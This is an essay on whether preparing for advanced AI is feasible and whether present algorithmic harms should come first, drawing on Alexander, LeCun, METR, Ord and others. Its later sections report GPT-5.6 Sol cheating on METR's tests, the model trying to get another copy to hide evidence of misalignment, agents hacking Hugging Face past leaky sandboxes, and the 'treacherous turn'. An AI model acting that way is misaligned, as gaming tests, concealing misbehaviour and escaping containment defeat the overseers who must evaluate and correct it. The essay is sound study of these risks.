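# Whether We Know Enough to Prepare for Advanced AI, and Whether Present Algorithmic Harms Should Come First

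## The two arguments and what divides them

Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build AI systems that already do some skilled work, and they aim to build systems that would do most of it. A superintelligence would be a still more capable AI system, one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but some researchers and officials want to prepare for it through laws, safety rules inside companies, and technical research on alignment, which means making a system pursue what its users or designers intend.

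Critics raise two objections to preparing for advanced AI. The information argument holds that people know too little about future AI systems for preparation to be possible or worthwhile. The present-harms argument holds that the harms machine learning causes now should take priority over harms from systems that do not yet exist. Machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, lets software find patterns in data instead of following rules written by programmers. These critics most often mean harms from the software that ranks feeds, search results and adverts. The same people often make both objections, and a reply to one is then mistaken for a reply to both.

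### The information argument

In its strong form, the argument concludes that preparation is impossible:

1. Preparing for a technology requires knowing enough about how it will work and fail to choose measures that would help.
2. Nobody knows that much about superintelligence, since its design may have little in common with present systems.
3. Nobody can find out until such a system, or something close to it, exists.
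4. Therefore nobody can prepare for superintelligence now.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument. It claims that when a question looks more than a decade ahead and depends on several assumptions, the uncertainty changes from "epistemic", which further study could reduce, to "aleatory", like the uncertainty about a die roll. A physician reads an MRI scan better than an eight-year-old does, but the essayist might give their views on a coming apocalypse equal weight.

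The comparison with chance is doubtful. Nobody decides how a die will land, but engineers will choose the design of a future AI system, and other people can influence some of those choices beforehand. The ten-year condition is also weaker than it was. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the nonprofit circle most worried about extreme risks now tends to place them a few years away, though many of its members used to say a decade. Outsiders have reason to dispute those forecasts, but a critic who dismisses the risks as too far in the future must first show that they are that far away.

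The strong form rests on a premise about how much knowledge preparation requires, but that amount varies with the measure. A method for checking a model's goals depends heavily on the model's inner workings, while a duty to report serious accidents to a regulator hardly depends on them at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) concedes that "we don't know what is coming next" and then argues for "process" rules, which aim to help governments and researchers identify and study risks before anyone settles on the right safeguards. Ignorance is a reason to start on such rules. The strong form is the claim that no preparation is possible, so a single measure that helps whatever the design turns out to be is enough to refute it.

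The weak form is harder to dislodge:

1. What people can learn now about future AI is so thin that most work relying on it will miss its target.
2. The same work will succeed more often later, when systems closer to the real ones exist, and enough time will remain to do it.
3. The money and the skilled people have better uses in the meantime.
4. Therefore preparing for superintelligence now is a poor use of effort.

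No single counterexample defeats this argument, because it is a claim about trade-offs. People who favour early work accept its logic in extreme cases. The talk *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* gives one: if AI is 500 years away, and nanotechnology or whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) will arrive in 20, obviously nobody should be working on AI safety. The disagreement is over the actual numbers, and above all over whether enough time will remain. The essayist Scott Alexander and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have taken opposite sides on that question.

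That makes the present pace of AI relevant. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At Anthropic, benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models manage much shorter tasks in real work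 than the benchmark curves imply, citing OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI.

METR's figures are harder to reconcile with the weak form. Waiting to prepare until advanced AI is close works only if enough time remains before it arrives, and faster progress shortens that time. Naam's data suggest there will be more time, provided that messy work stays hard for AI systems.

Some of the ignorance also concerns facts that are already known but not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. A disclosure rule could make that evidence public, a remedy that would not work for facts nobody knows yet. Disclosure would not end the argument, though, because METR adds that much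 of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how to act when they don't know what will happen. Economists call uncertainty "Knightian" when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and a contributor to *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how far it is justified to treat uncertainty this way. The economist Tyler Cowen stresses that "all the possibilities are distant" and concludes that society should "take the plunge" with AI. Alexander, who quotes him in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, replies that uncertainty about a danger is not evidence of safety.

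A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suspects that many machine-learning researchers dismiss the hypothesis of AI catastrophe for lack of evidence instead of assigning it a probability. That habit is sound in prediction, where claiming little guards against error, but people making decisions also prepare for events they have no sign are coming, as when they insure their houses against fire. Insurers, however, have long records of fires to work from, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection to basing policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe.

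### Collingridge's dilemma

The information argument is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a general version of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, when people can still control it, they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

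A technology becomes hard to control because people build their lives and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups that want to keep a technology gather around it and then obstruct change. An obvious example is a feed that advertisers, publishers and video makers depend on for income.

Collingridge accepted the premise of ignorance but did not conclude that people should wait. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates mistakes, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. He valued "corrigible" decisions, which are easy to correct once someone notices an error. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units and specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling also make a point that bears directly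 on the strong form: knowing about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even without working knowledge of the new technology.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of early intervention, such as extra safeguards after an interim test, often only add up. Delay can then be orders of magnitude worse. If AI behaves this way, the weak form is hard to defend even where early knowledge is poor. But that is itself a forecast about AI, and a defender of the information argument has no reason to accept it without support. Early rules can also become entrenched, even when they are mistaken.

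The late half of the dilemma applies to systems already in use, whose harms can be present but still poorly understood. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns that companies and public bodies keep deploying AI in high-stakes sectors, where people may not recognise the damage until it is significant.

### The present-harms argument

The argument for putting present harms first runs as follows:

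1. Machine-learning systems now in use cause serious harm.
2. People understand enough about that harm to reduce it if they put in the effort.
3. Effort spent on future systems comes out of the same limited supply of money, expertise and political attention.
4. When effort is limited, people whom existing systems harm have a stronger claim to it than people whom future systems may harm.
5. Therefore effort should go to present harms first.

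None of these premises depends on the future being unknowable. An official might believe, on evidence she finds convincing, that superintelligence has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe within twenty years. She would then reject both forms of the information argument, but she could still rank present harm first for reasons that a better forecast would not undermine. She may think that a government owes more to identifiable citizens whom it is failing today, or that others will have years to deal with the later danger while nobody else will deal with present harm.

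Someone can also doubt that we know enough to prepare for advanced AI without putting present algorithmic harms first. Cowen stresses how little anyone can foresee, and he argues from this that we should go ahead with AI. That argument doesn't require him to think that feeds or adverts do much damage.

Some people join the two arguments, saying that present harms come first *because* future ones are unknowable. Their version is weaker than the official's because it loses its main support if someone shows that useful preparation is possible. An opponent of the official's version has to argue instead about duties, or about whether the two kinds of work compete for the same resources. The second question is factual. A lawyer who drafts rules for social media and a mathematician who studies the goals of hypothetical machines, for example, may not draw on the same budget.

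### How ranking and training by reward work

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for a person. For a social feed, it typically first narrows a vast stock of posts to hundreds or thousands that might suit the user. A model trained on records of past behaviour then estimates the probability that the user will click on each remaining post, reply to it, watch it to the end and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has given that action, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first. Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, while one with a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and ranks higher. Companies call clicks, replies and time spent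 "engagement", and the score doesn't reflect whether people reply because a post informed them or because it enraged them.

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers train a reward model to imitate human judgement of another model's outputs. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the model until the difference between the scores predicts people's choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person has read.

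Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, uses those scores. The chatbot's model produces several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers repeat this over many requests, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model. For example, software can test whether a program runs correctly. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in those two fields but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

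Engagement and the reward model's score are both proxies, measurable quantities that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on the measured objective without doing the intended task. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer TheZvi complains of something like this in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds the model very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user meant. This is a reviewer's impression, unsupported by measurement, but it illustrates the problem.

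### Knowledge, priority and transfer

Because recommender systems and a superintelligence would both rely on proxies, their problems may have the same cause. If so, work on recommender systems might help with both, as Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon proposed in 2019, and we might not have to choose between addressing present and future harms. This depends on transfer, the degree to which methods, knowledge or rules developed for present systems still work on more capable ones. A common cause does not guarantee transfer. A recommender system picks from posts that people have already written, while a more capable system may write, plan and act by itself, so changing a few weights in a ranking formula may have no equivalent there.

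The dispute contains three separate questions. The first is what people can know in advance about AI systems that do not exist yet. Past forecasts, research plans and safety rules can help answer this, because we can compare them with the machines that arrived later. The second is which harms deserve priority. Evidence about the size of a harm and the cost of reducing it narrows the disagreement, but how much weight to give a person suffering now against a larger number who may suffer later remains a moral judgement. The third is whether work on present systems transfers to more capable ones. Testing this requires applying a particular method or rule to a more capable successor of the system it was made for and checking whether it still works.

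How much the two priorities compete for effort depends on how much work on present systems also helps prepare for advanced AI. If it helps a great deal, there is less reason to argue over which should come first, because the same work serves both. For people who accept the strong form of the information argument, work on present systems is the only preparation available, and by their own premises they cannot know whether it will be useful.

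## Starting early or waiting for the machine

In 2015 readers of Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog, put the information argument to him as a story about Alan Turing. Computer hacking is a big problem that nobody has fully solved, but if Turing had tried to solve it in 1945, he might have told people to keep their punch cards, which held a machine's data, in a locked box where German spies couldn't read them. The readers asked whether work on AI risk in 2015 would look any less foolish to people who had the real machines in front of them.

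Alexander answered with an essay. He had already argued in five steps for taking AI risk seriously: people will eventually build human-level AI; progress will continue far past that level; such a system will in time be so powerful that human survival depends on its goals; useful research on those goals is possible now; and we should therefore start now. He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps and only about 50% confident in the last two. The Turing story is an objection to the last two, so his essay defended the steps he was least sure of.

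### What Turing could have known

Alexander defended working out early what sort of problem people would face. He did not propose that anyone in 2015 try to write a program to give a machine of 2075 a conscience, which nobody could have done. He argued that some problems affect "broad categories of minds", such as every system that learns from reward or every system that makes decisions with formal mathematics, and he would have found it extraordinarily surprising if future AI did neither. He compared this with faster-than-light travel. We can't build a faster-than-light ship, but physicists already understand the light-speed limit and have an idea for getting round it, so engineers who needed the ship in a hurry would not have to discover relativity first.

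The locked box is better advice than the joke suggests. It means keeping a secret where an adversary can't reach it, and people who build computer systems still fail to do that. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one of the tasks. Turing could have supplied the rule in 1945, but he could not have said which files and permissions would matter. An early thinker can be right about the principle, as Genus and Stirling's point about classes of decisions implies, and still leave most of the work to people who have the machine.

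### Three examples, eleven years later

Alexander gave three examples of problems that affect many kinds of minds. The first was wireheading. When patients have electrodes implanted in certain brain regions and control the switch themselves, they press it thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. A machine that learns from reward has the same weakness, because it can get more reward by changing the reward signal directly than by doing its task. Alexander recalled hearing of a program that evolved code by scoring each version and breeding the best, until it produced code that set its own score to an absurdly high number. He imagined a superintelligence, built to cure cancer, that overwrites its count of cured patients and then takes over the world's computers to store a larger number.

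METR encountered a milder, related problem while trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden answer and also put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

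The measurement depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

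This is good evidence for Alexander's general claim that training on a score leads to reward hacking. It is weaker evidence for wireheading itself, because the model manipulated a test and did not overwrite the reward that trained it. METR says that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so training may not be the only cause.

Alexander was wrong about the timing, however. He wrote that dog-level AIs would not learn to hack their own reward and that even human-level ones might not, so the flaw could stay hidden until a system was superhuman. But a version of it appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol, which people could still inspect and switch off. METR did not think the model was significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, or that it could fully automate AI research.

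His second example was a threat modelled on Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Suppose someone demands $1,000 from an AI system and threatens harm worth $10 quadrillion if it refuses. The system puts the chance that the threat is real at one in a trillion. The expected loss from refusing is still $10,000, so a system that minimises expected loss will pay. More intelligence doesn't help, since it only makes the multiplication more accurate, and the person making the threat can always name a larger number. Designers could cap the size of any loss the system considers, but then it would treat every disaster above the cap as equally bad. Alexander expected most quick fixes to open new loopholes of this kind.

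Nothing in METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol resembles this, and the way present models work may be one reason. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, calculates how probable each possible next word is. It can answer without multiplying the probability of each event by how bad that event would be. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun says that a pure language model cannot plan by searching for the actions that best achieve an objective. He wants to build machines that can. Those machines would be closer to the calculating agent Alexander had in mind, so his second example is untested and may matter more later.

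The third example was the evil genie, a machine that does what people say instead of what they mean. A film robot told to bring peace decides to destroy all life. A robot that obeys Isaac Asimov's rule against letting humans come to harm through inaction would have to take over the government and ban cigarettes. Alexander thought no order could be specific enough to prevent this unless the machine was already built to do what people mean. He granted that an AI might understand the meaning perfectly, but said developers would still have to make it act on that understanding.

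That distinction has held up better than the genie comparison. Some of what METR counts as cheating broke rules stated in the task, so over-literal obedience can't explain it. Other recent cases fit the genie more closely, such as the behaviour TheZvi complained of in GPT-6.2 Astra, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Another may be the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. LeCun, who rejects Alexander's conclusions, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had built leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. If he is right that the agents did what they were asked, the attack is very close to what Alexander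 worried about.

So people in 2015 could know something true about the AI of 2026. It is less clear that they could do anything useful with it, because the warning about reward did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating. METR credits OpenAI with three practices that help catch misbehaviour. OpenAI avoids training against the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, because such training could lead a model to hide its intentions. It also monitors how its staff use the model, and it tells METR about incidents. A researcher in 2015 could have recommended the last two practices, but could hardly have recommended the first, because it applies only to a machine that reasons in readable text.

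That is only weak evidence for waiting, because hardly anyone had tried. Alexander noted that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as people had spent on AI risk in all of history. A field that small could fail to solve a problem for many reasons besides not knowing the future.

### The turbojet comparison

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, made the best-known case for waiting in an interview published as TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist and has since founded a company, AMI Labs. He said that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without a test and hoped that it didn't blow up. He argued that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. In his view, anyone can imagine hundreds of ways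 for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and engineers can't begin the equivalent work for superintelligence because "we don't even have a good design" for it yet.

This is a precedent for the weak form of the information argument. It also makes Alexander's best point count against him, because that point is a list of failures, which LeCun says anyone can produce. The record since 2015 partly supports LeCun, because describing reward hacking has been much easier than preventing it.

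TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind aviation safety. The note does not refute LeCun, since most people would say that air travel was worth developing. But it shows that his method works only when people notice the failures, the failures are small enough that somebody is left to fix the design, and the fix comes before the same fault does far more damage. Aviation met these conditions well. A crash is hard to miss, and although it kills people on board, the engineers, investigators and airline industry remain to fix the fault. An airline can also ground the rest of a fleet while it finds out what went wrong.

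LeCun thinks AI will meet them too. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and called them "totally preventable". At the VivaTech conference, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that email brought spam and scams and that people fixed those. "Fixed" is arguably too strong, but people did keep using email, and the damage stayed bearable.

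The Hugging Face attack fits his account because people discovered it, the company survived, and engineers can build better sandboxes. It also shows that "preventable" is less reassuring than it sounds. Passengers have died in many aircraft accidents that somebody competent could have prevented.

METR's report gives a reason to worry that people may stop noticing failures. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring because it thought a company able to catch cheating and concealment would probably catch worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, because training might have taught them to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says that a normal pre-release test can't show whether a model has improved or has only become better at hiding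 misbehaviour, and that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI had a legal right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Unlike an aircraft, a model might learn from its inspections how to pass the next one if developers keep adjusting it until the monitors stop raising alarms.

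### Systems that behave well until they are powerful

Alexander had made a more general version of this objection in 2015, borrowing the term "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Animals never evolved a defence against heroin in hundreds of millions of years, because until the past century no animal was clever enough to make it in pure form. A brain that works well in a rat can therefore become dangerous in a human. Similarly, a machine told to cure cancer may research new medicines while people can switch it off, because that is its best option. Once nobody can stop it, it may have other options, some of which could kill us. On this view, the machine passes every test until people lose the power to correct it, and then its behaviour changes.

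If that is right, refinement could make a system look safe without making it safe. But the heroin example also suggests a way to test for the problem. Alexander mentions that heroin affects rats much as it affects humans, so an experimenter who gave it to rats would have found the weakness long before any animal could make the drug. Testers can similarly give a weak model an opportunity it could not create for itself, such as an unlocked answer file or a convincing sign that nobody is watching, and see what it does. METR's tasks accidentally did something like this because of bugs in the test environment.

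The method works only if the model, like a rat in an experiment, can't tell when it is being tested. METR observed, however, that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

A weakness of the treacherous turn argument is that good behaviour can never count against it. Someone who believes it will see a misbehaving model as a warning and a well-behaved one as possibly deceptive. Developers could help by testing the auditors. They could deliberately train a model with a hidden fault, ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is, and see how often they succeed. If the auditors nearly always did, a clean result on a new model would be some evidence that it had no such fault. But they might still miss faults in a system much more capable than the ones they had practised on.

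Alexander also argued against waiting because time might be short. A human-level AI with faster processors, a perfect memory and all of Wikipedia would already be more than human. If it then improved its own design, it might go from human-level to superhuman in days or months, which would not leave decades for fine-tuning. He thought the schedule was tight even without such a jump. A survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, then 25 years away, and people had been thinking about Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a fully general solution. LeCun rejects the sudden jump, but his response to the tight schedule is weaker, since it rests on his belief that there will be more time.

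LeCun is not just waiting either. He told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make advanced systems safe, and he proposed hard-wiring a set of objectives so that a system could not produce an output that broke them. This is a safety principle for a machine nobody has yet designed, the kind of work Alexander said people could do early. The two men disagree more about how hard the problem is than about whether to start early. LeCun finds writing the guardrails "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". But laws for people work partly because judges interpret them sensibly and legislators amend them after a bad case. Asimov's rule about inaction leads to a ban on cigarettes only if nobody can correct the machine's interpretation.

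### If language models are the wrong machine

LeCun tells Manyika there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains. But he said at VivaTech that language models, though useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, offer no path to human-level intelligence. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he said in Seoul that they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. AMI Labs is working on "world models", which predict how a possible action would change the present state of the world. Given a goal, a system with a good world model would search for actions that lead to it. LeCun expects the industry to recognise the change of direction by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*.

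His motives don't make his technical argument wrong, but he has a stake in being right, since his company sells the alternative. He also admitted to TIME that his job at Meta influenced his opinions to some extent. His quarrel with the safety movement is partly about who may control AI. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that in November 2026 he accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating the dangers of models that anyone can download, and called this "medieval obscurantism".

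If the argument is right, some work on today's models will go to waste. One example is work on fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to shape a model's answers. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that fine-tuning covers common questions but leaves many rarer ones on which a model may produce nonsense, and French Tech Journal reports that he considers language models intrinsically unsafe. These statements are consistent if fine-tuning suppresses the dangers people have thought of and misses the rest. He would replace it with objectives built into the system, so better fine-tuning would be of little use for the machines he has in mind. The same may be true of monitoring a chain of thought, because his proposed systems make their predictions in an abstract internal representation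 and need not write out their reasoning in words.

Other preparations depend much less on how the AI system is designed. A sandbox that keeps a language model off the internet would also restrain a planner with a world model, though a more capable planner might need a better sandbox. Testers of any system have to keep the test answers out of its reach, and companies can report incidents whatever kind of software is involved.

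LeCun's doubts apply least to the kind of work Alexander recommended. A badly stated goal is more likely to cause trouble in a machine that searches for actions to reach it than in a chatbot. If language models are a dead end, studying how goals go wrong in general becomes more useful than studying how a particular chatbot misbehaves. The turbojet comparison also changes, because experience with chatbots would only partly carry over to the relevant machine, and most of the work comparable to the decades of refinement that made jets safe would still lie ahead. LeCun accepts this, since he told TIME that the engineering had not begun.

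### When a unit of work is worth most

Both men make unstated assumptions about timing. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay. The case for delay rests on what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less clearly people see it, so early work may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of the right one, or may be work that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

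But Ord also gave four reasons for acting early. A change of course does more good the sooner people make it. Education and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first. Early effort can also grow, and he thought an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has to be done in stages, as a skyscraper's builders must finish one storey before they start the next, so adding people at the end can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason.

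He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting the course and building up resources, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He was assuming that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. That decade is now over, and anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years has less reason to worry about nearsightedness.

Ord later added a note about a consideration he had missed, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents it in full. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. One more contribution will add little if it arrives late, after many people have had time to work on it, but much more if it arrives early, when only a few have. Some work now is therefore worth doing as a hedge, even if early arrival is unlikely.

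If people have no idea whether a problem needs ten units of work, a thousand or a hundred thousand, each tenfold increase in effort has about the same chance of solving it. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work, *x*. One more unit adds an amount proportional to the logarithm's slope, 1/*x*, so a unit added to a total of 100 raises the chance of success a hundred times as much as a unit added to a total of 10,000.

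Cotton-Barratt used this to compare present work on early AI, which comes within 20 years, with present work on late AI, which comes 20 to 70 years from now. He multiplied three ratios estimated by colleagues at the institute. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work on it was 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. The product is 3.3, so extra work on early AI came out about three times as valuable. But in his second model, where work done today attracts more work later, work on late AI came out about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He called the models crude and warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the result.

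The same reasoning applies to the choice between doing a piece of work now and doing it later. The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not Cotton-Barratt's. Suppose the risk arrives early with probability 0.2, when 100 units of work exist, or late with probability 0.8, when 10,000 exist. A unit done now counts in both cases, so if all of it proves usable, its expected value is 0.2/100 + 0.8/10,000 = 0.00208. A unit done late counts only if the risk arrives late, so its expected value is 0.8/10,000 = 0.00008. The early unit is worth 26 times as much, so it breaks even if about 4% of it proves usable.

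Nearsightedness on Ord's scale would not be enough to justify waiting here. Early work could lose nine-tenths of its value and still come out ahead. The result depends heavily, however, on the chance of early arrival:

| Chance that the risk arrives early | Value of a unit done now, if fully usable | Value of a unit done late | Usable share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00208 | 0.00008 | 4% |
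| 5% | 0.000595 | 0.000095 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.000199 | 0.000099 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.00011 | 0.0001 | 91% |

Someone who accepts Ord's figure of a tenth should prefer early research if the chance of early arrival is above about 8%, and should otherwise wait. If only 1,000 units would exist by the late date instead of 10,000, the break-even share at a 20% chance of early arrival rises from 4% to 29%, because late work is less crowded.

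A critic could also object to the 1/*x* rule, which assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is. If the problem certainly needs at least 5,000 units, then adding one unit to 100 achieves nothing and the hedge is useless. Cotton-Barratt says that people who know more about the difficulty should model it directly. Alexander cites the 345 years of work on Pascal's Wager as a reason to start early, but they could just as well suggest a problem too hard for a little extra work to help.

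Recruiting is a stronger alternative to early research than waiting is. In the first row of the table, one unit spent now on recruiting beats a fully usable unit of research if it produces more than 26 units of late work. Ord thought it could produce a hundred, but he expected such growth to level off once the most interested people had joined. Recruits who need ten years of training also cannot help if the risk arrives in five. Ord accepted that a field needs some early research to gain the credibility that attracts people.

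Almost all of the early unit's value in the first row, 0.002 out of 0.00208, comes from the case in which the risk arrives early. Present work therefore needs to suit machines that might arrive soon, which are more likely to resemble the ones we have. It doesn't need to suit the machines of 2075, contrary to the assumption in the Turing story. LeCun's doubts about language models matter here mainly as a reason to lower the estimated chance of early arrival. If he is right that these models are an "off-ramp", a person might reasonably move from the first row of the table to the third, where half of the work would have to prove usable. The choice between starting and waiting then depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. Ord returned to planning under that uncertainty in a 2026 essay on broad timelines.

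## Whether policy can rest on forecasts of AI catastrophe

Researchers and donors can act on a guess about when dangerous AI will arrive, since they mostly risk their own time and money. But a government that bans or licenses a technology limits other people's freedom and owes them an explanation. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI can't provide that explanation. Their claim is narrower than the strong form of the information argument. They accept that governments should do something about the risk, but deny that a forecast of, say, 10% justifies restricting AI development.

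Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the principle that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify, would take something valuable from companies and users to prevent a harm nobody has seen. Its proponents must be able to persuade a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can do that only by appealing to precedent, theory or personal judgement.

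### Precedent, theory and judgement

Most risk estimates, including insurers', are based on similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI catastrophe, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Forecasters can't learn from these cases whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is most of what they need to know.

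A good theory can make up for missing precedents, as it does for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how impact frequency falls with energy and extrapolate to sizes nobody has observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing a human-level system would need, which several forecasters base on guesses about the brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

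That leaves judgement, and here Narayanan and Kapoor turn to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in particular dangers and others "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting events such as wars and elections. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

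| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A pessimistic AI expert and an optimistic superforecaster therefore differed by a factor of at least 100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded good arguments.

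Either median would be alarming if it were well founded. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. In one scenario, an AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

### What a forecaster's record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't reveal the kind of forecasting error that matters here. They imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred.

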